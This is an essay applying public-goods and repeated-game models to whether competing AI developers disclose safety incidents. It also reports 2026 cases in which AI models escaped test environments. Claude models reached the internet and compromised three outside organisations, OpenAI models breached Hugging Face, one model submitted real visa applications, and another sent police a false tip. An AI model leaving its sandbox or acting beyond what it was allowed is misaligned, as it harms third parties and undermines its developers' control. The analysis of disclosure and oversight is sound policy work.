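# Sanctions and the sharing of safety incidents among competing AI developers

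## Why safety information is a shared good, and what limited reach means

In July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic searched its old test records and found that its Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Other companies that test their models in similar ways could repeat the mistake, and Anthropic encourages them to search their own records in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

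The leading AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, compete for the same customers. But they build and test their models in broadly similar ways, so an account of how one company's system failed is useful to all of them. The company that gives the account bears most of the harm. It gets bad press, may face a lawsuit or a regulator's questions, and helps its competitors for free. Rivals could in principle penalize a company for silence or carelessness, but each sees only part of what the others do and can penalize only some of them. Economists, biologists and physicists have studied how far cooperation survives under limits like these, mostly without considering AI.

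One company's disclosure can be very useful to a competitor, as the July case shows. Anthropic started looking for incidents because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed that its own models escaped a test and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement and that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Those dates come from Anthropic's own account. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, but this is a critic's inference.

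### The linear public goods game

A public good benefits every member of a group, including those who did not contribute to it. Taking the benefit without contributing is called free riding. A published account of a test failure is close to a public good because it is as useful to a second reader as to the first, and a company that posts it on the web cannot stop competitors from reading it. An account that circulates only within an industry group is less public because outsiders cannot read it.

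Researchers usually study the problem with the linear public goods game. Each of *n* players holds an endowment of *E* tokens, decides how many of them to put into a common pot, and keeps the rest. Every token in the pot then pays an amount *a* to every player, whoever put it there. If player *i* puts in *cᵢ* tokens, that player ends the round with

*E* − *cᵢ* + *a* × (*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *cₙ*)

and the game poses a dilemma when 1/*n* < *a* < 1. Because *a* is below 1, a player who puts in a token gets back less than the token. Because *a* is above 1/*n*, the players together get back more than the token. In *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) the pot grows by a factor *r* before the players divide it equally, which is the same game with *a* = *r*/*n*.

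Take five players with 20 tokens each and *a* = 0.4. A token in the pot returns 0.4 to its contributor and 2 to the group as a whole. If every player puts in either everything or nothing, they end up with these amounts:

| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | – |
| 4 | 32 | 52 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

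Whatever the other four do, a player who switches from contributing to withholding keeps 20 tokens and loses 8 from the pot, a gain of 12. So a player who cares only about its own tokens withholds. If all five do this, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 40 each would have had if everyone had contributed.

Contributors can gain even when some players give nothing. With three contributors and two free riders, each contributor ends with 24, more than the 20 each would have if nobody contributed. With only two contributors, each ends with 16 and would have been better off if neither had contributed. Similarly, a few developers could gain by sharing safety incidents among themselves while the rest benefit without sharing, though each of the few would still do better by dropping out.

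Sharing safety information differs from the game in some important ways. A developer that has found a flaw learns nothing new by publishing it. It benefits later, if rivals have fewer of the accidents that damage trust in the whole industry, or if they publish their own failures in exchange. So *a* may be much lower for the publisher than for everyone else, which would make silence more tempting than in the example. But a company may also publish because it expects the story to come out anyway, or because it wants a reputation for candour, and the game includes neither motive. The game explains why silence is tempting, but it doesn't show that companies will stay silent, and Anthropic did publish.

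### Sanctions, and who pays for them

A sanction is any penalty that others impose on an actor for something it did or failed to do, from public criticism to exclusion or a fine. Players can stop contributing when somebody cheats, but this also hurts those who didn't cheat. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* points out that, in a group where everyone can deal with everyone, one round of the game is equivalent to a set of two-player exchanges, one with each of the other players. In the example, each token contributed leaves its owner 0.6 worse off on balance and gives 0.4 to each of four others, so the contributor loses 0.15 in each exchange and the other player gains 0.4. In a real two-player exchange, a player could refuse to deal with only the partner who cheated, but a player who stops contributing to the pot in protest deprives each of the other four of 0.4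 per token.

Theorists therefore add a punishment that affects only the offender. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), for instance, includes punishers, who contribute to the pot and then pay a cost γ to take a larger fine β from each player who withheld. In the five-player example, withholding brings in 12 tokens. If β = 5 and γ = 2, two punishers take 10 tokens between them and leave the offender with a profit of 2, while three take 15 and leave the offender with a loss of 3.

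Suppose three of the four contributors punish. The fourth can keep its 2 tokens and still benefit from any good behaviour the fines produce in later rounds, which is known as second-order free riding. If all four reason this way, nobody punishes. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers widely regard second-order free riders as among the biggest obstacles to stable punishment. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) treats the sanctioning system as a public good that can be exploited, just as a forest or a grazing ground can. It adds that punishment will probably fail if it costs more than the fines it inflicts, even when every cooperator pays a share. A company that sanctions a rival might lose a customer or face a counter-accusation, so it has the same reason as the fourth contributor to hope that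 someone else will act first.

### Knowing and being able to act

In the example, every contributor knew who had withheld and could fine the offender. Companies can't count on having either that knowledge or that power. *Information reach* is the number of other actors that learn what a given actor did or found. *Sanctioning reach* is the number of other actors that a given actor can sanction. An offender has to fear only the actors that both know about the offense and can sanction it. Suppose two of the four contributors see the withholding, but only the other two can impose a fine. The offender then isn't fined, because no contributor has both the knowledge and the power.

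Information about safety incidents was missing in several cases in 2026. The Decoder reports that two of the three organisations Claude broke into had not noticed, and that Anthropic had been unable to contact the third. Those two had no reason to complain to anyone until Anthropic notified them on 27 July. When OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models in September, it called them an initial set and not a comprehensive account, according to Anews' *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI models exhibiting ‘misaligned’ behavior* (2026). Competitors are therefore left to judge the company largely on what it chose to release. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said in October that information about the safety of the most advanced models currently comes from the companies that develop them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost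 AI safety*. Being watched may also change behaviour before anyone is punished. Perc and colleagues write that experiments confirm people are more likely to cooperate when others can observe their decisions.

Developers may also all know that one of them has broken a commitment and be able to do little about it. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency announced that seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed a common text on AI safety. Developers undertake to give information about known risks, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), but the announcement specified no sanctions. As far as the announcement goes, a signatory could openly break the undertaking and face only the disapproval of the other six.

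### Sharing, reporting and responding

Who learns of a failure depends on how the news is shared. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of a particular incident. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering.

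| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by authorities | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
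| Recipients | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Competitors who learn of an incident through sharing can use the information but have few formal powers over the company involved. An authority that receives a report may have such powers but need not pass the information on, so the report may reach only one organisation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises the European Union's rules on this point because they do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry.

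Where to report near misses is disputed. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 makes a similar distinction. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the agencies count an AI agent's significant uninstructed actions as a "control incident" if they compromise the operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside the company. Under the guidance, a near miss falls short of an incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

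Hoefer gives an example close to the border between an incident and a near miss. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Even if no harm was done, this looks like an incident because the model had left the practice environment. If a filter had stopped the form from being sent, it would have been a near miss.

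The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses should generally be shared voluntarily. It says that if the law required a report of every anomaly, the serious cases would be lost among the rest, and companies would volunteer fewer early warnings. In its view, sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, combined with trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in the answer, but their worry that fear would discourage sharing is reasonable. Much depends on whether companies would report near misses voluntarily. The public goods game gives some reason to doubt that they would, since events that harmed nobody are also the easiest to keep quiet about.

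### What one company can do to another

Competitors cannot fine each other as the players in the game can. Public criticism is the sanction with the widest reach because it requires only knowledge of what the target did, not a contract or shared membership with the target. How much it hurts depends on who is listening. After a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. If a competitor had made the same criticism, listeners might have dismissed it as salesmanship.

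Exclusion from joint work affects only companies that take part in it or want to. The Forum's brief of May 2026 lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI was not among them, so it had no membership to lose. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a new standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Exclusion from that body would hurt more if customers or regulators came to rely on its standards. Exclusion also has a drawback for safety, because the excluded company stops receiving warnings and becomes more likely to repeat failures the others have already had.

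A company can also refuse to deal with a rival, but only if the two do business with each other. For example, a developer that rents out computing power or sells access to its models can cut off a rival that buys them. A joint boycott carries more legal risk than one firm's refusal, because competition law limits what rivals may do together. Even milder coordination draws suspicion. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking such exemptions (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026).

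A complaint to an authority can lead to sanctions against any company in that authority's jurisdiction, even one the complainant has no dealings with. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a possible "jailbreak" in Fable, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. This does not prove that Amazon wanted to punish anyone, and safety sharing is supposed to produce warnings about flaws. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the order partly to personality clashes and cites sources who thought it blunt and hasty. A company that goes to the government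 can prompt a sanction but has little control over how severe it is.

A *punishment network* is a diagram with an arrow from each company to every rival it can sanction. The network is complete when every company can punish every other, which takes 20 arrows for five companies. If the sanction is criticism, nearly all the arrows could be present, provided the news gets out. If it is refusal to deal or exclusion, many arrows are missing and some run only one way, such as from a seller of computing power to a rival that cannot easily buy it elsewhere.

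## Models of punishment when each actor can reach only some of the others

In the five-player example, a player who withholds all 20 tokens ends up 12 better off than one who contributes them. Fines deter withholding only if the player expects to lose at least 12. How much it should expect to lose depends on four quantities. The others detect the breach with probability *q*. Once they know of it, *k* of them are able to reach the offender, each of these punishes with probability *p*, and each fine is *F* tokens. The average loss is the product of the four. A player who keeps 20 tokens gives up 20*a* from the pot, so fines deter full withholding when

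*q* × *p* × *k* × *F* ≥ 20(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.4 the right-hand side is 12. If each fine is 6 tokens, these are the numbers of punishers needed:

| Chance of detection (*q*) | Chance that each punisher acts (*p*) | Average fine from each punisher | Punishers needed (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 |

Suppose detection is certain and each punisher acts half the time. A complete group of five just sustains sharing, because every member faces four possible punishers. A group of twenty in which only two members can reach any given offender fails, because the average loss is 6 tokens, half the gain from withholding. If four could reach each member, the group of twenty would sustain sharing exactly as well as the group of five. Deterrence therefore depends on the number of actors able to reach an offender, which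 group size alone doesn't determine. With only two punishers per member, the group of twenty would still sustain sharing if both always punished, or if each fine doubled to 12 tokens.

Group size can still matter because it can change *a*. In the version of the game where the pot doubles before the players divide it equally, *a* is 0.4 for five players but only 0.1 for twenty. With twenty players, withholding therefore brings in 18 tokens instead of 12, and deterring it takes six punishers instead of four.

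The condition has to hold for each member separately. Suppose eight others can reach each member in one half of the group, and nobody can reach the other half. Members of the second half can then withhold incidents without being punished, even though the average of four would be enough if it applied to every member.

It also assumes that an average loss of 12 deters equally however it comes about. With eight punishers and *q* = *p* = 0.5, the offender escapes without any fine slightly more than half the time if all the punishers learn of a breach from the same source, but only about 10% of the time if each finds out independently. The average fine is 12 in both cases, but an offender that dreads any fine at all would be deterred more when the punishers find out independently.

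A further assumption is that each punisher can impose the full fine on everyone it reaches. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, assume instead that punishers have a fixed amount of time and energy, so the harm to an offender depends on the proportion of punishers in the group. Two punishers in a group of twenty hurt an offender a quarter as much as two in a group of five. Which assumption fits depends on the sanction. Publishing a criticism takes about the same effort in a large industry as in a small one, whereas investigating each rival's conduct takes more effort with each additional rival.

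### Why punishers leave the job to others

Now suppose each fine costs the punisher 2 tokens. Six players can reach the offender, detection is certain, and each player punishes half the time, so the total fine averages 18. If one player never punishes, the average is still 15, which is enough to deter the offender. Because no single punisher is decisive, each is tempted to leave punishment to the others, which is known as second-order free riding.

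Once two of the six have dropped out, the remaining four threaten a fine of exactly 12 tokens. If another leaves, the fine falls to 9 and withholding becomes profitable, so each of the four is decisive. An offender that withholds 20 tokens costs every other player 8 tokens a round, so a decisive punisher benefits from paying 2 to restore the offender's contributions, provided that more rounds follow. In a single round the punisher gains nothing, because the fine comes after the players have contributed.

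Spare punishers therefore protect the group if one of them fails to act, but they also give each punisher a reason not to act. Players rarely know how many others will act, so several may decide at the same time that they are not needed, leaving the group with fewer than four punishers. Experiments can test how people actually behave in this position.

### Retaliation that spreads

The deterrence condition counts only sanctions from actors who can reach the offender directly. If the actors expect to keep dealing with one another, an offender can also suffer losses through actors it never cheated, because its victims start treating third parties differently. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, distinguish two forms of this mechanism, which economists call community enforcement. Small groups whose members see one another's behaviour accurately can threaten to exclude or punish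 the offender. Large groups, whose members know less about the past, can rely on "contagion", in which a breach causes uncooperative behaviour to spread.

Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that contagion can sustain cooperation even when each player knows only its own experience. Pei (2023) sets out the model in *Lecture 16*. In every round, an even number of players pair off at random, without learning who their partners are, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector paired with a cooperator earns 1 + *g*, while the cooperator loses *l*. Everyone starts by cooperating. Once either player in a pair defects, both defect in all later rounds, whoever their partners are.

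To see why this might deter cheating, suppose first that the same two players met in every round and never forgave a defection. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of a point earned in the next round. Permanent cooperation is worth 1/(1 − *δ*), while cheating brings 1 + *g* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when *δ* ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*), which for *g* = 0.5 means a discount factor of at least one third. With random partners, a player must be more patient to be deterred, because it can cheat several others before retaliation reaches it. Among twenty players, the number who defect after one breach can grow from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and then 20, so the whole group takes at least five rounds to stop cooperating.

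But the victim may prefer not to retaliate. After the first breach it knows that very few players are defecting, and by cooperating in the next round it slows the spread of defection and protects its own future earnings. The threat works only if victims want to carry it out. Pei explains that Kandori's theorem ensures they do by making *l*, the loss from cooperating with a defector, so large that victims won't risk cooperating when they might meet another one. The required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows, and a single accidental defection destroys cooperation for good.

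Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved both problems by making the punishment milder. In one version, as Pei describes it, everyone sees a random public signal after each round, which with some probability triggers an amnesty. Raising that probability makes cheating more attractive, but it also gives victims less reason to protect the group by not retaliating. At the right probability, a player is exactly indifferent about being the first to cheat. Once someone else has cheated, one more defector does less additional damage, so the victim prefers to retaliate. If players are patient enough, this works for any values of *g* and *l* and any number of players.

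Ellison describes the result in the abstract as robust to small amounts of noise. Pei cautions that the amnesty deals well with independent, occasional mistakes, but that if some players always defect, others may come to believe that defectors are common and see no reason to cooperate after an amnesty. The second case is more relevant to a group with one persistently careless member.

Contagion also depends on the victim gaining something by retaliating. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects at least gains in the current round. Pei contrasts this with a game between buyers and sellers in which a buyer who has met one careless seller would lose by distrusting the next, who is probably careful. The buyer therefore trusts again, and the breach has no consequences. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solve this problem by delaying retaliation until a later phase, when buyers expect many others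 to be retaliating and their own restraint would no longer stop the spread. Their solution requires patient players and a large community, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

AI developers also know who their rivals are, so they do not need to punish strangers at random. Kandori's second result is closer to their situation. It shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with the player's conduct. Strangers can then refuse to cooperate with only the offender, instead of spreading the punishment to innocent players. However, somebody has to keep the labels accurate and up to date.

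### Who sees whom

Random pairing leaves out lasting connections between particular players. Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, models a group in which each player observes only its neighbours' contributions, but observes them perfectly. Players choose how much to contribute, and unlike in the linear game, each further unit a player contributes benefits the others less. In the simplest strategy, a player contributes a fixed amount until it sees a neighbour fall short, then stops permanently. Its own neighbours see this and stop too, so the punishment spreads through the network. Wolitzky shows that no combination of rewards and punishments can support more cooperation than this strategy if cooperation must hold regardless of what players know about who has observed whom.

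If everyone is equally well observed, the amount of cooperation the network can support depends on a single number, its "effective contagiousness". This number is the sum, over every round after a breach, of the expected number of players who have learned of the breach by then, multiplied by *δ* once for each round that has passed. A player who learns *d* rounds later than a direct observer therefore counts only *δ* to the power *d* as much.

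In a ring of twenty players, each watches only the two beside it. Two players see a breach at once, two more learn of it in each following round, and the last finds out nine rounds after the first two. With *δ* = 0.8, these nineteen observers count for as much as 8.8 immediate ones. A complete group of five has only four immediate observers, so the ring supports more cooperation, even though each member's two direct punishers would be too few to meet the deterrence condition. With *δ* = 0.4, the nineteen count for only about 3.3, and the group of five does better. Short reach therefore matters less when players care enough about the future for later punishment to matter to them.

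This comparison applies to a pure public good, where the value of a contribution to each member does not depend on the size of the group. If the benefit has to be divided, the result depends on the fraction of the group that learns of a breach, and the complete group of five does better even at *δ* = 0.8. A published account of a safety incident is closer to a pure public good.

Wolitzky also finds that adding a link to a fixed monitoring network increases every player's maximum contribution. The model can therefore help calculate how much cooperation an information-sharing body would add, whereas Ellison's result shows only that sufficiently patient players could cooperate without one. Wolitzky's (2014) corrigendum to *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* adds a condition for networks in which some players do not benefit from some of the others' contributions. It is enough that everyone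 on a shortest path between a contributor and a player who benefits from the contribution also benefits from it. Intuitively, retaliation passes through these intermediaries and may stop at one who does not benefit.

### When others cannot check a report

In these models, news spreads through players' actions, which is slow but hard to fake. Reports are faster, but a witness can lie or say nothing. *Repeated Games and Networks* (Nava, 2015) surveys the conditions under which reports can support cooperation. In a 1996 model by Ben-Porath and Kahneman, players publicly announce what they have seen others do. If at least two others observe each player, very patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

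Two observers are needed because the group cannot check the word of only one. Suppose only B observes A, and B announces that A withheld information. If the group always believes B, B can have A punished at will, but if it ignores unconfirmed accusations, A can withhold without being punished. With a second observer, a false announcement conflicts with a true one, and the group can sanction the inconsistency. Two observers who lie together would still defeat the system. Even two independent observers would be hard to secure for advanced AI models, because most safety information comes from the developer itself.

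Messages may also have to pass through someone with a reason to stop them. In a 1998 model by Renault and Tomala, which Nava describes, players communicate only through their actions. Their result requires the network to stay connected when any single player is removed. If A and C are connected only through B, B can suppress or distort anything that passes between them. Renault and Tomala don't require that punishing be in the punisher's own interest, so punishment may fail even in a well-connected network if its members would rather not carry out their threats.

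A truthful witness may have the same doubts. In the token example, a report that makes an offender contribute again is worth 8 tokens a round to the witness. If accusing the offender would cost the witness more than that, perhaps because the two do profitable business together, the witness does better by keeping quiet. A company's decision to report its own failures raises different questions, because the reporter is also at fault.

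Mistakes are harder to contain when players see only their neighbours. Players can try to contain them by punishing for a limited number of rounds and then forgiving, but Nava explains that a player's neighbours may disagree about when its punishment of somebody else should end. The player cannot meet both expectations, so one neighbour takes its behaviour for a new offence and the punishments start again. Xue solved the problem in 2004 for players arranged in a line. Cho extended the solution to networks without loops in which neighbours can talk, and in 2011 to any network, provided that everyone sees the same random public signal. In practice, a common signal that a dispute is over, such as an announcement by a body that all the parties recognise, might serve the same purpose.

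### Neighbours on a grid

Physicists and biologists have studied limited reach by simulating players who copy neighbours who are doing better, rather than calculating the consequences of cheating. The researchers then see which behaviour spreads. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) places the players on a square grid of at least 160,000 sites. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four nearest neighbours, so it plays with only 12 others.

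When players meet at random instead, punishers die out. Contributors who don't punish do better than those who do, and once the punishers have gone, the free riders take over. On the grid, the two kinds of contributor form separate clusters. Each cluster faces the free riders on its own, and if the fine is large enough, the free riders displace the other contributors but not the punishers. Limited reach helps the punishers because it separates them from second-order free riders, who contribute but leave the punishing to others. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) confirms part of this mathematically for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Above a certain strength, punishment either eliminates free riding or produces an endless cycle among the three behaviours.

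Separation doesn't always last. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) reports simulations with *a* = 0.4, where a full contribution is 1 and each fine costs the punisher 0.8. Once the fine exceeds about 1.0, punishers beat free riders wherever the two meet directly. But contributors along the border do better by not punishing, because fining there is costly. Others copy them, forming a thin layer of non-punishers, and free riders break through where these non-punishers cluster. As a result, free riders usually still won at fines of up to about 1.5, and punishers took over completely only when the fine reached about 2.1.

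The effect of punishment also depends on who punishes. Helbing and colleagues modelled free riders who fine other free riders. Raising the fine increased cooperation up to a point and then reduced it, because these players fined one another until they died out. Powers and colleagues let free riders punish contributors, as some people do in experiments. In their simulations, this could prevent cooperation from evolving across a range of group sizes and rates of mixing, although earlier writers had argued informally that dividing a population into groups would favour those who punish free riding.

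*Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox, 2015) contains the clearest case of an enforcement method whose effect reverses when the population is divided. In its model, dividing the population into communities connected only by migration generally helps cooperation, because the more cooperative communities grow faster. Replacing ordinary punishers with monitors, who also force free riders to contribute, slightly increases cooperation in a single mixed population but can reduce it in the divided one. A plausible explanation is that forced contributions also enrich communities with many free riders, which weakens the advantage of the cooperative ones.

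In these models, whether limited reach helps or hurts therefore depends on the cost of a fine, who is able to punish, and whether contributors who don't punish can settle next to free riders. The models also describe very large populations that learn by imitation, so they are better at showing how punishment might fail than at predicting what a few companies with lawyers and strategists would do.

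In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) model where to use a limited capacity to punish. Their punishers double both the fine and its cost in groups where at least half the members contribute. These punishers eliminate free riders at a basic fine 10 to 20% lower than the one needed by punishers who double the fine where most members withhold. In the abstract, they claim a similar saving over uniform fines, but their simulations across the whole range of fines and costs compare the two doubling rules with each other, so the evidence for that claim is weaker.

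### Paying for punishment in advance

Players can punish one another individually (peer punishment) or pay into a fund used to punish on their behalf (pool punishment). Szolnoki and colleagues compare the two.

| | Peer punishment | Pool punishment |
|---|---|---|
| When a punisher pays | After an offence, for each offender | In advance, whether or not anyone offends |
| Size of the fine | Grows with the number of punishers | Fixed, if at least one group member has paid in |
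| How easily others spot a non-payer | Hard while nobody offends | Easy, because payment comes first |

With a fund, deterrence depends on whether the fund can reach the offender, not on how many members can. In the token example, a single fine of 12 is enough if detection is certain, or 24 if the fund detects half of all breaches. A fund could therefore sustain cooperation in a group of twenty even if each member can be reached by only two others. Its weakness is that members pay even when nobody misbehaves, so a member can always save the fee by leaving others to finance the fund.

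In most of the simulations by Szolnoki and colleagues, peer punishers did better than pool punishers, who survived only when peer punishment was weak. Sometimes the two undermined each other and the free riders won. Nobody in this model fined second-order free riders, the contributors who failed to pay into the fund. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, added such a fine. When it exceeded the fee contributors owed the fund, the punishers displaced the second-order free riders. With a fee of 1 and a fine for non-payers set at half the fine for free riders, the fund failed when free riders were fined 1.99 and succeeded when they were fined 2.01.

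Perc also tracked whether the fund could cover its costs. It sometimes could when as many as half the players contributed nothing, but never while even a small fraction contributed to the public good without paying into the fund. However, the fund in this model can fine every player on the grid, wherever its supporters are, whereas an industry association that financed sanctions from its members' fees could not fine a developer that had never joined.

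## Models of why a company discloses or hides a safety incident

Nobody can punish a company for hiding a failure that nobody else knows about. A company that finds an incident in its own records can therefore either tell its rivals, which makes them safer, or keep quiet and avoid the harm that disclosure would cause it.

### The discloser's calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice to disclose or hide an incident depends on how many rivals would learn of it. Six companies would each lose 200 if an accident damaged trust in the whole industry. Each rival that learns of the incident fixes the same flaw in its own systems, which lowers the probability of the accident by one percentage point and is therefore worth 2 to each of the six companies. Disclosure costs the disclosing company 10 in bad press and legal fees, however many rivals it tells.

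If the company can reach three rivals, it would gain 6 and lose 10 by disclosing the incident, so it keeps quiet. The six companies together would have gained 36, or 26 after subtracting the disclosing company's loss. Even the two rivals it couldn't reach would have gained 6 each, because the accident would hurt them too.

| Situation | Gain from safer rivals | Cost of disclosing | Expected penalty for silence | Net result of disclosing |
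|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rivals reached | 6 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| All five rivals reached | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three rivals reached, cost halved | 6 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Three rivals reached, penalty of 20 with a 25% chance of detection | 6 | 10 | 5 | +1 |

A wider channel lets the company break even at best, because it has only five rivals to tell. It may even leave the company worse off if the cost grows with the number of rivals told. Suppose the cost of 10 consists of 1 for writing the report and 3 for each rival that might leak it or use it in a sales pitch. Telling all five would then cost 16 and still return only 10.

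Under a version of the deterrence condition, a penalty for silence works only if the chance of detection times the total penalty exceeds the shortfall of 4. With a 25% chance of detection, any penalty above 16 is enough. With a 5% chance, it has to be above 80, and a company that hides an incident well can lower the chance further.

The rivals could also pay for the information. If each of the five rivals paid the discloser 1, the discloser would have a net gain of 1 and each rival would still gain 5. But they would have to agree on a price before knowing what the information was.

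### When sharing replaces a company's own spending

Economists studied a similar choice in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to share information about computer break-ins. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two firms that each minimise the expected loss from a breach plus their own spending on security. When one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other.

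In the simplest version of the model, a dollar a partner spends on security protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own, if the partner shares what it learns. Suppose each firm would spend $10 alone. If each shares half of what it learns, each spends $6.67 and receives the equivalent of $3.33 from the other, so both are as secure as before for two-thirds of the money.

Sharing can also raise or lower security. In one of their examples, the probability of a breach is 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)), where *x* is the firm's own spending and *y* is what it gains from its partner's spending. If a breach costs 100 and each firm shares three quarters of what it learns, each cuts its spending from 9 to 4, and the probability of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. In another example, sharing cuts spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and raises the probability of a breach slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still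 better off because it saves more than it loses through the extra risk, but customers who would also suffer from a breach might not be.

These results assume that an outside body makes the firms share. If the firms can choose, each has a reason to hold back, because the more it gives, the less its partner spends and the less the partner then has to give in return. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm shares. But a firm that receives nothing from its partner loses nothing by sharing, so the argument rules out only two-way sharing. Two-way sharing fails in this model even though the firms face no bad press or leaks and gain nothing when a rival suffers a breach.

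As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other members' losses and paying back a fixed sum, set so that the charges cancel out on average if everyone shares fully and spends the right amount. In the six-company example, a company facing this charge would count the whole 36 and disclose. The organisation running the scheme would have to verify every member's losses and know how likely they had been.

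Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, find that sharing can instead increase security spending. In their model, two firms selling competing products choose how much to spend on security and how much to share before they set prices. Sharing exposes a firm to leaks that drive customers away. But customers trust its competitor more when they know it is getting help, so the competitor can raise its price, which lets the sharing firm charge more too. When one firm shares more, the other also shares more and spends more on security. The incentive to share is strongest when the products are close substitutes, because those firms gain the most from softer price competition.

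In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, neither firm shares information if sharing reduces customer demand for the competitor's product instead of raising it. The incentive to share is also weaker if the information lowers the competitor's cost of serving each customer, since the competitor can then cut its prices. When sharing is profitable, the firms still share less than would maximise their joint profits, and even that joint optimum is less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want firms to coordinate their sharing through a common body, with a law that stops them from using it to fix prices.

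An AI developer's disclosure might either reduce or increase its rivals' own safety work. A repair that rivals can copy saves them the work of finding it, but news of an unfamiliar kind of failure may give them a reason to look for that failure. Gordon and colleagues mention in a footnote that spending would rise if shared information made a firm's own efforts more productive, but they call this unrealistic. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 seems to have had roughly that effect on Anthropic, which then searched its own test records.

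### What outsiders can infer from silence

Customers and regulators may draw conclusions from a company's silence. Suppose everyone knows that four companies have each completed a safety review, and the reviews found 0, 1, 2 and 3 serious incidents. Each company can publish its result for free and cannot falsify it. If all four stay silent, customers assume an average of 1.5 incidents at each. The companies with 0 and 1 therefore do better by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 2.5 at each of the other two, so the company with 2 publishes as well. Only the company with 3 is still silent, and customers can infer its result. Economists call this process unravelling.

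This argument works only if companies cannot lie. Gordon and colleagues point out that most models of trade associations assume that members report truthfully. Outsiders must also know that a company has something to publish, and they often don't know that a safety incident has occurred.

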